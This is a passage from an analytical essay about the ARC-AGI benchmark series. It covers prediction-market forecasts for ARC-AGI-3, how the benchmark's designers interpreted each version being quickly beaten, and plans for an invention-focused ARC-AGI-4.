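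ARC-AGI-3 surprised the traders most. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* market put the chance that a model would match the human baseline that year at 16%. One trader put it below 1%. Another made the same mistake as the designers, expecting AI to complete nearly all the games by the end of the year but to score only 4–25% because it would use too many actions.

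Traders had good reason for doubt under the original scoring. One of them had played a game in 469 actions, well under the baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6% because a couple of levels had gone slowly. Some traders reconsidered their positions after the April scoring change, which reduced the penalty for slow levels. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November with the Provider Adapter, but no model had done so in the Standard harness by December.

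Forecasters were more accurate once models had started to improve quickly. In June 2026, Manifold traders gave a 52% chance that a verified model would reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027, and Astra reached it in September with either harness. In July, the median Metaculus forecast for the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 was 96.5%, and the record in November was 95.8%.

### Which readings came first

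The designers don't consider a version a failure because it didn't last long. ARC Prize's December 2025 review compares the series to a refinement loop in which AI improves, the foundation studies what it still can't do, and then designs the next test to target that. In March 2026, ARC Prize wrote that earlier versions had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents".

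ARC-AGI-1's designers partly said beforehand what a high score would mean, which they would have had to do to predict a breakthrough. At the 2024 launch they called for systems that learn at test time. In the interview, Chollet said he thought a system that solved ARC without brute force, starting only from Core Knowledge, would be a huge milestone, though not necessarily AGI. He thought people could then program computers by showing them two or three examples of the output they wanted.

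o3 did much more work at test time than earlier models, as the founders had said a solution would. But it had trained on vast amounts of text and on ARC puzzles, not just on Core Knowledge, and it did not bring in programming by example. OpenAI had also released its first reasoning model in September 2024, when it scored 18%. ARC-AGI-1 therefore didn't reveal that a new kind of model existed. It showed, three months later, how strong that kind of model had become.

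The link between ARC-AGI-2 and coding agents came afterwards. In December 2025, ARC Prize wrote that the benchmark was being used to demonstrate refinement loops. By March 2026, according to TBPN Digest, Knoop was telling interviewers that agentic coding had saturated ARC-AGI-2 with models from November and December 2025. But the best verified score in December was 54%, and GPT-5.5 did not reach 85% until a month after Knoop's interview.

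The two labels overlap, since a coding agent also writes something, tests it and revises it. But the models on the main leaderboard return a grid and by default can't run code, so any connection has to come from how companies trained them. According to Summify, Chollet suggested that companies had trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass its tests, and that similar methods worked on ARC-AGI-2. He said models could become more useful this way without improving in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

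If Chollet is right, ARC-AGI-2 marked a real change in AI but failed to measure what he had designed it to measure, so it can't serve as evidence of both that change and the ability he meant to test. Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea, a company that is trying to replace deep learning with program synthesis, so they have an interest in the view that language models improved without becoming more intelligent. The view may still be right, but someone without that interest should test it.

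In 2024, the founders interpreted the test's lifespan quite differently. Knoop said that the longer ARC survived, the stronger the argument that progress had stalled and new ideas were needed. By the same logic, a quick fall is evidence against a stall. Chollet said that an easy way to hack the benchmark would reveal a flaw in it. A test can fall quickly because progress hasn't stalled, because the test is flawed, or because somebody has found the new idea, and the date alone isn't enough to determine which.

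ARC-AGI-3 is the best case for the designers because Knoop said in advance what success on it would signal. In March 2026 he expected it to show that agents could work effectively in open-ended, unfamiliar domains, beyond applications such as coding that developers had prepared by hand. When Astra succeeded, ARC Prize was more cautious. It called the result a step change but said that the games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The two statements can't both be full accounts of the same score. Checking Knoop's claim would require evidence from real work, such as whether models that do well on the games can also handle software or procedures they have not seen before, and whether models that do badly on the games fail at this too.

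### ARC-AGI-4 and the end of the series

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. In March, Knoop said that work on it was under way and that a fifth version was planned. He hoped for a release each year for the next two years if progress warranted it, but did not commit to a timetable.

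The foundation's view of invention by AI has been changing. In its December 2025 review, it described machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation as "well within the realm of science fiction". A year later, it cited OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It saw these as signs that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalized them, using the same abilities as in ARC-AGI-3. But a proof that had eluded mathematicians since 1859 presumably needed some new ideas, so the foundation will have to explain how it distinguishes invention from working through a problem.

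Scoring will be harder too. A grid puzzle has one correct answer known to its author, and a game has a winning state, but an invention is valuable partly because nobody specified it beforehand. The foundation could ask for an original solution to a problem whose results a computer can check, but it would then have to tell whether the solution was original or found by trying many known methods. In September it was also considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

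A test of invention may also conflict with the principle behind the series, since every version so far was supposed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Ordinary people are not usually good at inventing things on demand in a 90-minute session. If ARC-AGI-4 needs experts, a low AI score would no longer show that the system lacks something most people have. A test of small inventions might avoid this problem, for instance a game in which the player has to devise a tool the designer never provided.

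Chollet based his test for AGI on this principle. By his test, AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Since September 2026, the best model has scored nearly 100% on all three versions, using the Provider Adapter where needed. These scores don't satisfy the test, because it may still be possible to make such tasks even if the foundation has none ready. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a long wait for the next version means that no such tasks are left or only that the designers are slow.

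Chollet doesn't expect to run out of new versions soon. In the Y Combinator interview, he predicted that AGI could arrive around 2030, at about the time of ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7. If one version is released each year after ARC-AGI-3, those two would appear in 2029 and 2030.
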